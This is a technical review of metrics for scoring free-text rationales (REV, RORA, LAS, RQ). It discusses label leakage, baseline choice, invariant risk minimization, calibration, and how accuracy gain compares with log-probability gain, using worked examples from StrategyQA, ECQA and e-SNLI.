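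The reply is reasonable for a researcher who has the gold labels, but a high score could mislead someone who doesn't have them and is deciding whether to trust a single answer. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) tested a related measure of informativeness on models that answer questions about images, for readers who can't see the image. On a scale from 0 to 1, explanations of correct answers scored on average only 0.004 higher than explanations of wrong ones. One explanation scored 1.00 even though the model had wrongly said that a photo was taken at noon, mentioning shadows that suggested the sun was at its peak.

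Their version used GPT-4o instead of the log-probabilities of trained evaluators to identify the new information in an explanation, so the result is evidence about informativeness in general more than about REV's formula. Xiang Ren and Swabha Swayamdipta worked on both REV and this version.

### When the baseline already contains the label

*RORA* criticises REV's choice of baseline, B, partly because B contains the label, so H_V(Y|B) may be close to zero. The gain can't exceed that entropy, so even an excellent rationale would then score close to zero.

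This is most likely when every question has the same few labels. The published code for *RORA* includes a StrategyQA question about whether there were greater landslides than the 1980 US presidential election. The answer is "true", and the vacuous rationale begins "There were greater landslides". An evaluator can predict "true" or "false" from such sentences mainly by detecting whether they contain a negation.

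The rationale "The answer is True" or "The answer is False" gives an estimate of the size of the effect. It should remove all the remaining uncertainty, so its gain roughly equals the V-entropy of the baseline. The gain is 0.673 nats with the question as the baseline but only 0.147 with B, because B has already removed nearly four fifths of the uncertainty. The human-collected facts score −0.038.

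The same thing probably happened on e-SNLI. A sentence saying that one statement implies or contradicts another restates the label. Nearly all the human rationales in e-SNLI also reveal the label, so an evaluator with both texts should be almost certain of it. If so, H_V(Y|B) is close to the average score of 0.075 nats, far below the 1.099-nat entropy of three equally likely labels.

Chen and colleagues explain the low scores on e-SNLI differently, saying that most of the rationales follow a template such as "A implies B" and contain no reasoning. That may be true, but the REV scores can't confirm it, because good rationales could not have scored much higher.

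On the other three datasets, the objection fails. Average REV scores reached 0.794 on ECQA, 0.405 on CoS-E and 1.392 on QuaRTz, so the baseline evaluators must have had at least that much uncertainty left. (The QuaRTz figure can exceed the 0.693 nats of a two-option choice because the evaluator writes the label out as text.)

### When the evaluator has not read the question

REV gives its evaluators B instead of the question, whereas people judge a rationale after reading the question and never see B. *RORA* criticizes this as an unnatural way to judge an explanation, and reports that a rationale that merely restated the question scored 0.436. The paper doesn't name the dataset for this figure, but it was probably not StrategyQA, where the score could hardly exceed 0.147. In the same paper, human rationales scored 0.284 on ECQA.

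The mushroom example shows why the score is high. B is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." If the rationale is "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", the evaluator only has to find the part of B that the question lacks, which is the answer. With B as the baseline, the question is close to the best possible rationale.

The two baselines therefore have opposite weaknesses. In this example with invented probabilities, the first row gives the probability of "refrigerator" from the baseline alone, and the others give it after adding a text:

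| Text added | Probability with X | Gain over X (nats) | Probability with B | Gain over B (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | | 0.55 | |
| Informative rationale | 0.80 | 0.693 | 0.80 | 0.375 |
| Copy of B | 0.98 | 0.896 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Copy of X | 0.40 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.578 |

With either baseline, a rationale that copies the baseline scores zero, but one that copies the other text scores higher than the informative rationale. The two probabilities of 0.98 are equal because the evaluator reads both X and B in each case.

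This may also explain the scores of 1.36 and 1.47 for the rationales about housework and the film. Both repeat much of the question's wording, which would help an evaluator pick out the answer in B. But the popcorn rationale also repeats part of its question and scored below zero, so repetition does not always produce a high score.

The score of −0.010 for "The answer is ..." on ECQA is harder to explain, because that sentence should also show the evaluator which words of B are the answer. *RORA* says that the rationale doesn't determine the label on this dataset without the question. That explanation would make sense if the evaluator had to give the number of the correct option, but not if it had to write out the answer. Alternatively, the evaluator may never have learned to use sentences of this form.

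Letting the evaluator read the question alongside B would not solve the problem. *RORA* writes this adjusted version of REV as I_V(X,R→Y|B), and the chain rule splits it into two parts:

I_V(X,R→Y|B) = I_V(X→Y|B) + I_V(R→Y|X,B)

The first part doesn't involve the rationale. The second is close to zero for every rationale, because X and B together already reveal the answer. The adjusted score would therefore be nearly the same for a good rationale, a bad one and an empty one.

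### Choosing between the two baselines

The objections apply to different datasets:

| Dataset | Does B nearly give the label away? | Can restating the question score well? |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Probably | Little room for any gain |
| StrategyQA | Largely | Little room for any gain |
| ECQA | No | Probably |
| CoS-E | No | Probably |
| QuaRTz | No | Possibly, but untested |

B is a poor baseline when there is a small fixed set of labels, as in e-SNLI and StrategyQA. Using the question as the baseline instead leaves much more uncertainty for a rationale to remove, but the researcher then has to deal with rationales that state the answer.

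It is harder to decide whether to use REV when the answers vary from question to question. On ECQA, REV gives vacuous rationales a score near zero and ranks the sources of rationales as people do, which RQ and LAS did not do. It is reasonable for comparing the average rationales of several models that write in a similar style. It is less suitable for picking the best individual rationales, or for training a model to write them, because the model could raise its score by repeating the question.

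Researchers can check for both weaknesses by scoring a copy of the question and a copy of B along with the real rationales. If either copy outscores the human explanations, the baseline is unsuitable for that dataset. Adding more of the question or answer to the baseline can't remove both weaknesses, because an evaluator given both the question and the answer has nothing left to predict. The remaining option is to keep the question as the baseline and stop the evaluator from using the parts of the rationale that reveal the answer.

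## Label leakage

A rationale leaks the label when it states or paraphrases the answer. For example, "The answer is True" states the answer without giving any reason for it. If a true-or-false question gives no clue to its answer, the V-entropy is 1 bit before the evaluator reads this rationale and zero afterwards, so the rationale has a conditional V-information of 1 bit, the highest possible.

Conditional V-information measures how much easier a rationale makes the label to predict. A rationale that states the label therefore scores high by definition, since nothing makes the label easier to predict. Changing the predictive family doesn't fix this, because any evaluator that can use an ordinary explanation can also use a statement of the label.

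But the sentence would give someone who doubted the answer no additional reason to believe it. It helps the evaluator only because the writers of the evaluator's training rationales knew the answer. If the writers had to guess and were right 60% of the time, the same sentence would provide only 0.03 bits. *RORA* argues that a good explanation should instead support the answer through some mechanism, such as a chain of deductions.

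### How common leakage is

Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of human rationales in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI leak the label. These rates are probably a little too high, because a simulator that reads only the rationale can also guess the label correctly by chance. If the simulator picks one of three options at random whenever a rationale doesn't leak, the true rates are about 78% and 95%.

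A rationale can leak the answer without containing it. Rajani and colleagues found the answer in only 58% of CoS-E explanations. In e-SNLI, a rationale's grammar may be enough to reveal the label. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* that "A is a B" tends to go with entailment and "A is not a B" with contradiction, whatever A and B are.

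A good rationale may also leak the label. The informative frisbee rationale describes a disc "designed for skimming through the air", from which a simulator could easily predict "air". Hase and colleagues say that leaking doesn't make an explanation bad. Rejecting every leaking rationale would discard nearly all of e-SNLI, so a useful score has to exclude the leaked information and measure the rest.

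Leakage also depends on what a model is given and how it is instructed when it writes a rationale. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares reasoning that models wrote with and without being given the answer. In one comparison, giving the model the answer raised the share of texts that stated it within their first fifth from 36.5% to 48.7%. Different instructions lowered that share even when the model still had the answer. Rationales written for a known answer tended to score well under RQ and REV, and part of that advantage could come from leakage.

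### The target of RORA

RORA (Robust Free-Text Rationale Evaluation) treats a rationale R as a leaking part, R_L, and a remainder, R_N. It aims to measure only what the remainder adds to the question:

I_V(R_N→Y|X) = H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X,R_N)

The chain rule shows what this leaves out:

I_V(R→Y|X) = I_V(R_N→Y|X) + I_V(R_L→Y|X,R_N)

RORA keeps the first term and drops the second, which is the leak's contribution once the evaluator has everything else.

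One StrategyQA question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-collected facts are that Chuck Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. To create a leaking version, the researchers added "The answer is True." Without a correction for leakage, the average gain is 0.121 nats for such facts alone and 0.673 for the facts plus the answer. The leak adds 0.552 nats, and a perfect correction would give both versions an average gain of 0.121.

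### Training an evaluator to ignore the leak

The two parts are usually too entangled to cut apart, so RORA trains an evaluator that ignores the leak. This takes three steps.

To find the tokens that leak the label, RORA first trains a small model to predict the label from the rationale alone. For StrategyQA, the model is FastText, a simple classifier that averages word vectors. Integrated gradients, an attribution method, is then used to estimate how much each token contributed to the prediction. It adds up the prediction's sensitivity to that token as the input changes from blank to the full text. RORA averages each token's contribution over the dataset and marks every token above a threshold. The assumption is that a small model can't follow an argument, so whatever it relies on is probably a shortcut.

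Next, a T5 model fills in the marked spans again, once for each possible label. "The answer is True" stays the same in one version and becomes "The answer is False" in the other. Both versions keep the question's real label, so the stated answer no longer predicts it. The model mostly restores marked words that don't depend on the label, which limits the damage from marking too many tokens.

Finally, the evaluator trains on all versions with invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method for learning predictors that are optimal on several datasets at once. If L_e is the average loss on the version written for label e, training minimises

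Σ_e [L_e + λ(dL_e/dw)²], with w = 1

Here w is a dummy factor that multiplies the evaluator's outputs, so changing it would make the predictions more or less confident. If the derivative isn't zero, a different level of confidence would work better on that version, so the evaluator isn't optimal there and incurs a penalty.

In the version where every rationale ends with "The answer is True", half of the real answers are false. An evaluator that relies on this sentence and gives "true" a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 2.31 nats and a derivative of 2.25. With λ = 10, the value the researchers used, the penalty is about 51. An evaluator that ignores the sentence and always gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 nats and no penalty.

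If the rewrites were perfect, ordinary training on all versions would be enough, because the stated answer would be unrelated to the real one. In practice, raising the penalty's weight λ from 1 to 20 made the scores for facts with and without the added answer converge. Above 100, the evaluator also lost the useful content, and scores fell towards zero.

The final score is the usual mean increase in the label's log-probability over a baseline evaluator trained only on the question. The test rationales are the originals, including any leaks. The score will be too low if training suppresses useful information and too high if some leakage still affects the evaluator.

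### Why masking is not enough

Masking the leaking tokens would be simpler, but the gap can still be a clue. Suppose a rationale says "Aristotle did not use a laptop", and a researcher masks "did not". The evaluator then receives "Aristotle [gap] use a laptop". A plain positive statement would have "used", so the form "use" suggests that the gap hides a negation. In pilot experiments for *RORA*, models learned to exploit clues like this.

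IRM can't correct for leakage if its two datasets are the original rationales and the masked ones. Suppose the stated answer always reveals the label, and without it the rest of the rationale makes one option 90% likely. An evaluator can use the stated answer when it is there and the rest when it isn't. This strategy is optimal on both datasets, so IRM doesn't penalize it, yet a leaking rationale still scores 0.325 nats higher on average than one without the stated answer. RORA's rewrites prevent this because they include wrong answers as well as right ones.

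*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested masking on models that reason in writing before answering questions about images. The more often the reasoning mentioned the model's answer, the more probability the model assigned to it, even when it was wrong. This made the model's confidence a poor guide to whether its answer was right.

A score of 1 means that a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. On questions that need outside knowledge, one model scored 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Masking every mention of the answer raised the score to 0.475, reversing most of the drop, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On mathematical questions, however, even random masking made the scores much worse, possibly because it removed steps of the argument.

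### Results on StrategyQA and ECQA

*RORA* compares four kinds of rationale on 229 StrategyQA questions. The second column uses T5-Base as the evaluator, and the third uses DeBERTaV3-large, a stronger model. LAS is an accuracy gain, here written as a fraction:

| Rationale | RORA | RORA with DeBERTa | REV | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-collected facts | 0.115 | 0.381 | −0.038 | 0.024 |
| Facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.348 | 0.145 | undefined |
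| Vacuous rationale | 0.043 | 0.026 | −0.005 | 0.131 |
| The answer only | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.147 | undefined |

RORA gives the facts almost the same score with and without the answer, and both scores are close to the target of 0.121. REV gives its highest score to the bare answer and its lowest to the facts. LAS is undefined for two of the four kinds of rationale because every rationale of those kinds leaks the label.

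RORA doesn't remove the leak completely. With T5, the bare answer still scores a third as high as the facts. With DeBERTa, the ratio falls to 6%, mainly because the facts score much higher. A stronger evaluator can presumably do more with a list of facts that doesn't state the reasoning.

The scores also depend on the detection threshold. With DeBERTa, lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the vacuous rationale's score to about zero. The researchers chose their thresholds partly by inspecting a small sample of the training data. Anyone applying RORA to a new dataset could instead use "The answer is ..." as a control and adjust the settings until it scores close to zero.

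Leakage is harder to detect in ECQA because each question has its own options, so no fixed word reveals the label. Human explanations scored 1.30 nats, or 1.33 with the answer added. The bare answer scored 0.025, but the vacuous rationale scored 0.325, close to the 0.398 for human rationales from CoS-E. Either the CoS-E rationales add little to a restatement, or RORA has more trouble detecting an answer inside an ordinary sentence than after "The answer is".

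On ECQA, REV ranks the five kinds of rationale in nearly the same order as RORA, so RORA's advantage is smaller. The advantage is mainly that RORA doesn't reward a rationale for repeating the question, which its evaluator already gets as input.

### Agreement with human judges

The researchers also scored rationales that four language models wrote for the same StrategyQA questions. Three crowdworkers rated each one from −1 to 3, on the same scale that Chen and colleagues used for REV. These are the averages:

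| Writer | Human rating | RORA | REV | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 0.283 | −0.066 | 0.161 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.32 | 0.253 | −0.083 | 0.215 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.16 | 0.100 | −0.035 | 0.084 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.39 | 0.061 | −0.013 | 0.027 |

RORA ranks the models in the same order as people do, while REV ranks the weakest one first. But RQ and the uncorrected entropy gain also produce the human ranking, so RORA's agreement with people is not evidence that removing leakage helps.

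Comparing individual rationales is more informative. RORA's pointwise scores correlated at 0.36 with the human ratings, against 0.05 for REV. This is a clear improvement, but it accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ratings, so RORA is still a weak guide to the quality of a single rationale. StrategyQA also puts REV at a disadvantage, because REV's baseline largely reveals the label when every answer is true or false.

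Neither RORA nor the ratings test whether a rationale is true, since the workers were told to ignore factual errors. One model-written rationale is meant to show that the Great Wall of China could connect the Dodgers to the White Sox. It gives the wall's length as 1,948 km, places the teams in Los Angeles and Chicago, and ends with "The answer: yes." The two cities are about 2,800 km apart, so the stated length supports "no", and only the last sentence supports the label.

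### A proof whose last line is the answer

RORA's target assumes that the leaking part of a rationale is different from the part that explains. A short proof shows where this breaks down. The question is whether 221 is prime:

1. 13 × 17 = 221.
2. A number with a divisor other than 1 and itself is not prime.
3. So 221 is not prime.

Line 3 states the answer, so it seems to be the leak. How much the proof loses without it depends on the evaluator, as these invented probabilities for the correct answer show:

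| | Strong evaluator | Weak evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| With lines 1 and 2 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| With all three lines | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gain from lines 1 and 2 (nats) | 0.673 | 0.182 |
| Further gain from line 3 (nats) | 0.010 | 0.501 |

The strong evaluator can derive the conclusion without line 3, so removing that line barely reduces the proof's value. For the weak evaluator, removing it reduces the value by nearly three quarters.

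In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed a similar difference in real models. They gave weaker models growing portions of a stronger model's reasoning about problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. When the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only once the reasoning had stated the answer. When they could continue the reasoning themselves, 88.11% came before that point, though some of these would have needed no help because the weaker models could solve 16% to 46% of the problems alone. An evaluator that outputs label probabilities immediately can't continue the reasoning either, so it will probably undervalue a proof without its last line.

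Removing line 3 may not be enough, because line 1 is also enough to determine the answer. In a dataset of such questions, proofs that a number isn't prime would contain a multiplication, and proofs that it is prime would list divisions that fail. A small model could learn that a multiplication sign means "not prime", and RORA would then mark the sign as leakage and rewrite it. A perfect proof could therefore score near zero. RORA in effect treats evidence as leakage if a small model can use it, even when the evidence is valid.

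Evidence and answer also overlap in the existing datasets. One ECQA question asks which town is known for disco. The human explanation contains the sentence "The town Rio de Janeiro is known for disco", which is almost identical to the vacuous rationale. The rest of the explanation rules out the other four options, which also leaves only one answer. In the logic puzzles that Cheng and colleagues used, the solution has many parts, each of which is both a step in the reasoning and a piece of the answer. Models that had to answer immediately first succeeded, on average, when 82.8% of the parts had appeared.

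For long reasoning, a researcher can cut the text where the answer first appears. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) scores reasoning by how accurately weak models answer after reading increasingly long portions of it. Excluding every portion that contained the answer changed the ranking of 12 models only moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.839. Cutting the text is much simpler than RORA, but it works only if the answer comes late and is easy to recognise, and it would keep line 1 of the proof.

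### Predicting something the rationale does not state

Another approach is to change what the evaluator has to predict, so that stating the answer no longer helps. Hiding the label names isn't enough. Poché and colleagues tested explanations of text classifiers with the class names replaced by codes such as "Class_0", so the evaluator had to learn from examples and explanations what each code meant. As a control, they used explanations that only named the predicted class, such as "surgeon". These control explanations gave no information about how the classifier worked, yet they beat every real method of the type tested. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because synonyms reveal the same thing. Poché and colleagues recommend always including such a control.

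Sia and colleagues avoid leakage by never using the explanation to predict the original label. They work with sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI and use the explanation to rewrite the second sentence. If that sentence is "The dog is barking at the girl" and the explanation is "The dog is an animal", the new sentence is "The animal is barking at the girl". A model that predicted "entailment" and generated this explanation should predict "entailment" for the new pair too. If it doesn't, the explanation is inconsistent with the model's behaviour.

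The method assumes that the explanation states a simple relation between two things that is enough to justify the label. Even when this holds, the rewriting can go wrong. For example, the second sentence might be "The boy is outside", and the explanation might say that tire swings usually hang outdoors. Swapping the terms mechanically would replace "the boy" with "a tire swing". *RORA* objects that the explanations for most other tasks are too complex to convert into logic.

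In more recent work, such as that of Mayne and colleagues, the evaluator predicts the model's answer Y′ to a related question X′, given the original question X and answer Y. The V-information gained from the rationale R is I_V(R→Y′|X,Y,X′). The baseline here can include both the original question and its answer, unlike REV's, because the evaluator still has to predict Y′.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies this method to questions about a passage, keeping the passage and changing the question. Peter Hase, first author on the LAS paper, also uses it in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026). That paper compares a simulator given the model's reasoning with one given only its original answer, so it doesn't need to sort explanations into leaking and non-leaking groups.

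With the new question, a high gain now means that the rationale helps predict how a model behaves, whether or not the model's answers are correct. The method also requires answers to this question, which a researcher can get from a language model at any time, but the people who wrote the rationales in CoS-E and ECQA are no longer available.

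## Where accuracy gain and entropy gain disagree

RQ and LAS count correct answers, while REV and RORA average log-probabilities. The four scores also differ in their baselines and labels, so a disagreement between two of them can have several causes. Computing both accuracy and average log-probability with the same evaluators, question baseline and labels would isolate the effect of how predictions are scored.

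### What each score registers

On a question with two options, accuracy changes only when the label's probability crosses 0.5. Log-probability changes with every movement, by an amount that depends on the ratio of the new probability to the old one:

| Probability without | Probability with | Accuracy gain | Rise in log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.547 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.040 |
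| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0 | 1.504 |

The first rationale removes most of the evaluator's uncertainty about the label, but its accuracy gain is zero. The second barely changes the evaluator's probabilities, yet its accuracy gain is 1. The third makes the label four and a half times as probable, but its accuracy gain is also zero because the evaluator's top choice is still wrong.

The two scores can be compared by the thresholds they count. When the label's probability rises from p to q, it passes every threshold θ in between, and

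ln(q/p) = ∫ dθ/θ, from p to q

The log score therefore counts every threshold θ with weight 1/θ, whereas accuracy counts only the threshold at 0.5. The weights are largest near zero, and a threshold at 0.001 has 500 times the weight of the one at 0.5.

Accuracy is also coarse in small samples. In Poché and colleagues' experiments, each run has 20 test predictions, so its accuracy moves in steps of five percentage points. They pooled five runs at a time to reduce the steps to one point.

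### Opposite signs

The two gains can even have opposite signs. Suppose an evaluator answers ten two-option questions. Without rationales, it gives the correct label 0.6 on five of them and 0.4 on the other five. With rationales, it gives the correct label 0.7 on nine questions, but on one that it had right, the probability falls to 0.0001:

| Questions | Probability without | Probability with | Accuracy gain on each | Rise in log-probability on each (nats) |
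|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.560 |
| Four | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.154 |
| One | 0.6 | 0.0001 | −1 | −8.700 |
| Mean of all ten | | | 0.4 | −0.528 |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, but the mean log-probability falls by 0.53 nats. Nine questions gain a total of 3.41 nats, and the tenth loses more than twice as much. If the probability of the tenth question's correct label had fallen only to 0.02, the gains and the loss would have roughly cancelled.

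Relative to its size, the entropy gain is less precise than the accuracy gain here, although it was more precise in the earlier four-question example. The entropy gain has a standard error of 0.91 nats, which is larger than the effect, while the accuracy gain of 0.4 has a standard error of 0.22. Log-probability uses more of the information in each prediction, but one extreme value can dominate the result.

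Entropy gain can also be positive while accuracy falls. In the earlier example with vague rationales, the entropy gain was 0.34 bits and accuracy fell by 20 points.

### Proper scoring rules

The theory of probability forecasts helps explain which of the two scores to trust. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, call a rule proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting their true beliefs. The rule is strictly proper if any other report has a higher expected penalty.

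Zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper. If the correct answer is A with a probability of 0.7, forecasts of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 for A all have an expected zero-one loss of 0.3. Their expected log losses are 0.685, 0.611 and 1.389 nats, so only log loss favors reporting 0.7. Accuracy therefore can't distinguish an evaluator whose probabilities are accurate from one whose probabilities aren't when both choose the same answers.

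Averaging the rise in the label's probability would not be a proper scoring rule, although it would avoid both the jump at 0.5 and the huge penalties. Exaggerated confidence would improve the score. If a label's true probability is 0.7, the expected probability of the correct label is highest when the evaluator gives that label a probability of 1.

But strictly proper scores disagree on the ten-question example. The Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, is also strictly proper, and it improves from 0.260 to 0.181 when the evaluator reads the rationales. It improves, as accuracy does, because its penalty for one question can't exceed 1. The entropy gain is negative because the log score penalizes confident mistakes especially heavily.

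Dimitriadis and colleagues show the same effect in real solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a slightly lower error rate than those of Trinity College Dublin (27.3% against 27.5%) and a better Brier score (0.184 against 0.193). But the agency's mean log loss was infinite, because it had given zero probability to an outcome that then happened.

Opinions differ on whether the log score should be this severe. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected that under the log score a mistaken probability of zero is "an unforgivable sin", and he called that value judgment unacceptable.

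Selten's objection has some force for rationales. A fall in the correct label's probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 subtracts 2.30 nats, slightly more than the 2.20 nats that a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 adds, even though the rise is much better evidence of whether the rationale is useful. However, a text that makes an evaluator nearly certain of a wrong answer is worse than one that leaves it uncertain, and accuracy ignores this difference.

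The log score has the practical advantage that it needs only the probability of the correct label, while the Brier score needs the probabilities of all the options. With three or more options, the log score is essentially the only proper scoring rule with this advantage.

### Calibration and overfitting

Entropy gain also depends on whether the evaluator is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the paper that gives this example, found that the large image and text classifiers of the time were usually overconfident.

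Overconfidence can reverse the sign of the entropy gain. Suppose the baseline evaluator is right on 60% of two-option questions and always has a confidence of 0.6, so its loss is 0.673 nats. The evaluator that reads the rationales is right on 80%:

| Confidence with the rationale | Loss with the rationale (nats) | Accuracy gain | Entropy gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.173 |
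| 0.99 | 0.929 | 0.20 | −0.256 |

Both rows describe the same answers and the same rationales. Hase and colleagues avoided T5's probabilities because T5 was poorly calibrated. Poor calibration is a good reason not to use raw probabilities, but it doesn't rule out log-probability altogether, because calibration is often easy to improve.

Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which divides the evaluator's raw scores by a single positive number before turning them into probabilities. Researchers choose the number that gives the lowest log loss on held-out examples. This division never changes which option has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same.

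This correction also fits the definition of V-entropy. For a typical network, dividing the output scores by a constant is the same as rescaling its last layer, so the corrected network belongs to the same predictive family V. If the corrected network has a lower expected loss, the original was not the best member of V. Researchers should correct both evaluators, since correcting only one would bias the gain, and they should fit the corrections on examples that they don't use for the final score.

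Miscalibration often develops during training. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, Guo and colleagues saw a network's test error fall from 29% to 27% while its test log loss rose. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more confident, but its accuracy on new examples doesn't match that confidence.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that overfitting also lowered their V-information estimates on SNLI while accuracy barely changed. They attribute this to the models becoming less certain of correct labels long before they started to choose wrong ones. If the probability of a correct label falls from 0.95 to 0.60, its log-probability drops by 0.46 nats, but the prediction is still correct.

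Entropy gain is therefore a better early warning of overfitting than accuracy gain, but training for too long also distorts it more easily. A researcher who saves each evaluator's most accurate checkpoint may get one with poor log-probabilities.

### A bound on the error rate

Log loss does place a limit on errors. If an evaluator's top choice is wrong, some other option has at least as much probability as the correct label. The correct label then has a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss is at least 1 bit. If the top choice is right, the log loss is at least zero. On every example, then, the log loss in bits is at least as large as the zero-one loss. Averaging over all examples gives

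error rate ≤ cross-entropy in bits

This bound holds for any number of options and for any evaluator, calibrated or not. The two sides are close in the example with vague rationales, where the evaluator that reads them has an error rate of 45% and a cross-entropy of 0.47 bits. The bound is useless when the cross-entropy is 1 bit or more, because no error rate can exceed 100%. This happens in the ten-question example, where the evaluator with rationales has an error rate of 10% and a cross-entropy of 1.79 bits.

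The inequality gives an upper bound on each evaluator's error rate, but it doesn't extend to accuracy gain, which is the difference between the two error rates. A drop in the upper bound doesn't prove that the error rate has fallen. In the ten-question example, the upper bound rises from 1.03 to 1.79 bits while the error rate falls from 50% to 10%.

Even with only two labels and evaluators that both report the true probabilities given what they read, the entropy gain only loosely limits the accuracy gain. An entropy of 0.60 bits means an error rate of at least 14.6% by Fano's inequality and at most 30% by Kovalevskij's bound. For 0.469 bits, the limits are 10% and 23.5%. As far as these limits show, a rationale that lowers the entropy from 0.60 to 0.469 bits could therefore raise accuracy by anything from zero to 20 points. *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary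 Classifications* (Hu and Xing, 2012) confirms that Fano's limit is exact and tightens the upper one by accounting for how common the rarer label is.

A different kind of guarantee measures how far an evaluator is from the best predictor. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, prove a result that takes a simple form when the family contains the predictor with the true probabilities:

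excess error ≤ √(2 × excess log loss in nats)

"Excess" means the amount above the lowest value the family can reach. If an evaluator's log loss is only 0.02 nats above the minimum, its error rate could be as much as 20 percentage points above the minimum error rate. The theorem also compares predictors that read the same input, whereas a gain compares an evaluator that reads the rationale with one that doesn't.

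### Scores for single rationales

The difference between the scores is most obvious for single rationales, where an accuracy gain can only be −1, 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues compared REV, LAS and RQ on 250 rationales that GPT-3 wrote for the correct answers to CommonsenseQA questions. Three crowdworkers had judged whether each rationale supported the answer and, if so, whether it contained enough information.

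LAS was zero for 56% of the rationales and positive for only 35%, while RQ was zero for 60% and positive for only 23%. A zero can mean that the evaluator was right both with and without the rationale because the question was easy, or wrong both times because the rationale didn't help enough. Chen and colleagues counted a positive REV score as a judgment that the rationale supports the answer, and these judgments agreed with the human ones 80% of the time.

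This is good evidence that accuracy gains are too coarse for single rationales, but weaker evidence that REV measures support well. Chen and colleagues describe the 250 rationales as high quality, so people probably accepted most of them, and a rule that accepted every rationale might also have agreed with people often. REV also has a different baseline from the other two scores, so log-probability may not be the only reason it did better.

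Some of Chen and colleagues' individual examples from ECQA show how the scores part ways:

| Answer | Content of the rationale | REV | LAS | RQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "baseball stadium" | People eat hot dogs there and need a ticket | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| "die" | An injection can lead to death, and "you can be injected into your own body" | 1.46 | 0 | 0 |
| "laughter" | Guests meet new people at a party and are likely to hear laughter | −0.10 | 1 | 0 |
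| "pay to" | Waiters get paid to serve customers | 0.10 | −1 | 0 |
| "desk" | Desk drawers hold office supplies, and an office is likely to have several | −4.75 | −1 | 1 |

The last rationale supports "office" instead of the model's answer, "desk". REV and LAS are negative because they evaluate the rationale against the model's answer. RQ evaluates it against the gold label, which the rationale apparently made easier to predict.

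REV separates the first two rationales, which LAS and RQ both score zero, but it scores the partly nonsensical one higher, so a finer scale does not guarantee a correct ranking. REV's scores for "laughter" and "pay to" are close to zero, so their signs probably mean little. The LAS scores of 1 and −1 could also reflect small changes that were just enough to switch the evaluator's top choice.

### One swap on StrategyQA

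*RORA* allows a cleaner comparison. One of its control scores omits the correction for label leakage and is simply the entropy gain with the question as the baseline. RQ has the same baseline, uses the same gold labels and has the same type of evaluator, T5-Base. These are the two scores for eight kinds of rationale on 229 StrategyQA questions, with RQ as a fraction:

| Rationale | RQ | Entropy gain (nats) |
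|---|---|---|
| Facts plus the answer | 0.406 | 0.673 |
| The answer only | 0.406 | 0.673 |
| Vacuous rationale | 0.376 | 0.505 |
| GPT-4 | 0.316 | 0.501 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.311 | 0.412 |
| Human-collected facts | 0.138 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.121 | 0.155 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.071 | 0.102 |

The eight kinds form 28 pairs, and the two scores order only one pair differently. RQ ranks the human-collected facts above Llama 2's rationales, while entropy gain ranks them below.

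The difference in RQ is 0.017, or about four of the 229 questions, which is well within the range of chance. If, for example, the two kinds of rationale led to different results on 40 questions, a difference of four would mean a split of 22 to 18, which 40 coin tosses could easily produce.

The difference in entropy gain isn't reliable either. It is 0.034 nats per question, or 7.8 nats in total. One question could account for all of it if the human-collected facts lowered the correct label's probability from 0.6 to 0.00025 and Llama 2's rationale left it unchanged. Without the scores for individual questions, we can't tell whether the difference is spread across many questions or comes from a few confident mistakes.

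Leakage is another possible explanation. *RORA* reports that the full correction lowers the score of Llama 2's rationales from 0.155 to 0.100, but lowers the facts' score only from 0.121 to 0.115. The facts then score higher, as they do under RQ. Some of Llama 2's advantage in entropy gain may therefore have come from rationales that give away the answer. Human ratings can't resolve this, because the crowdworkers rated only the rationales written by models.

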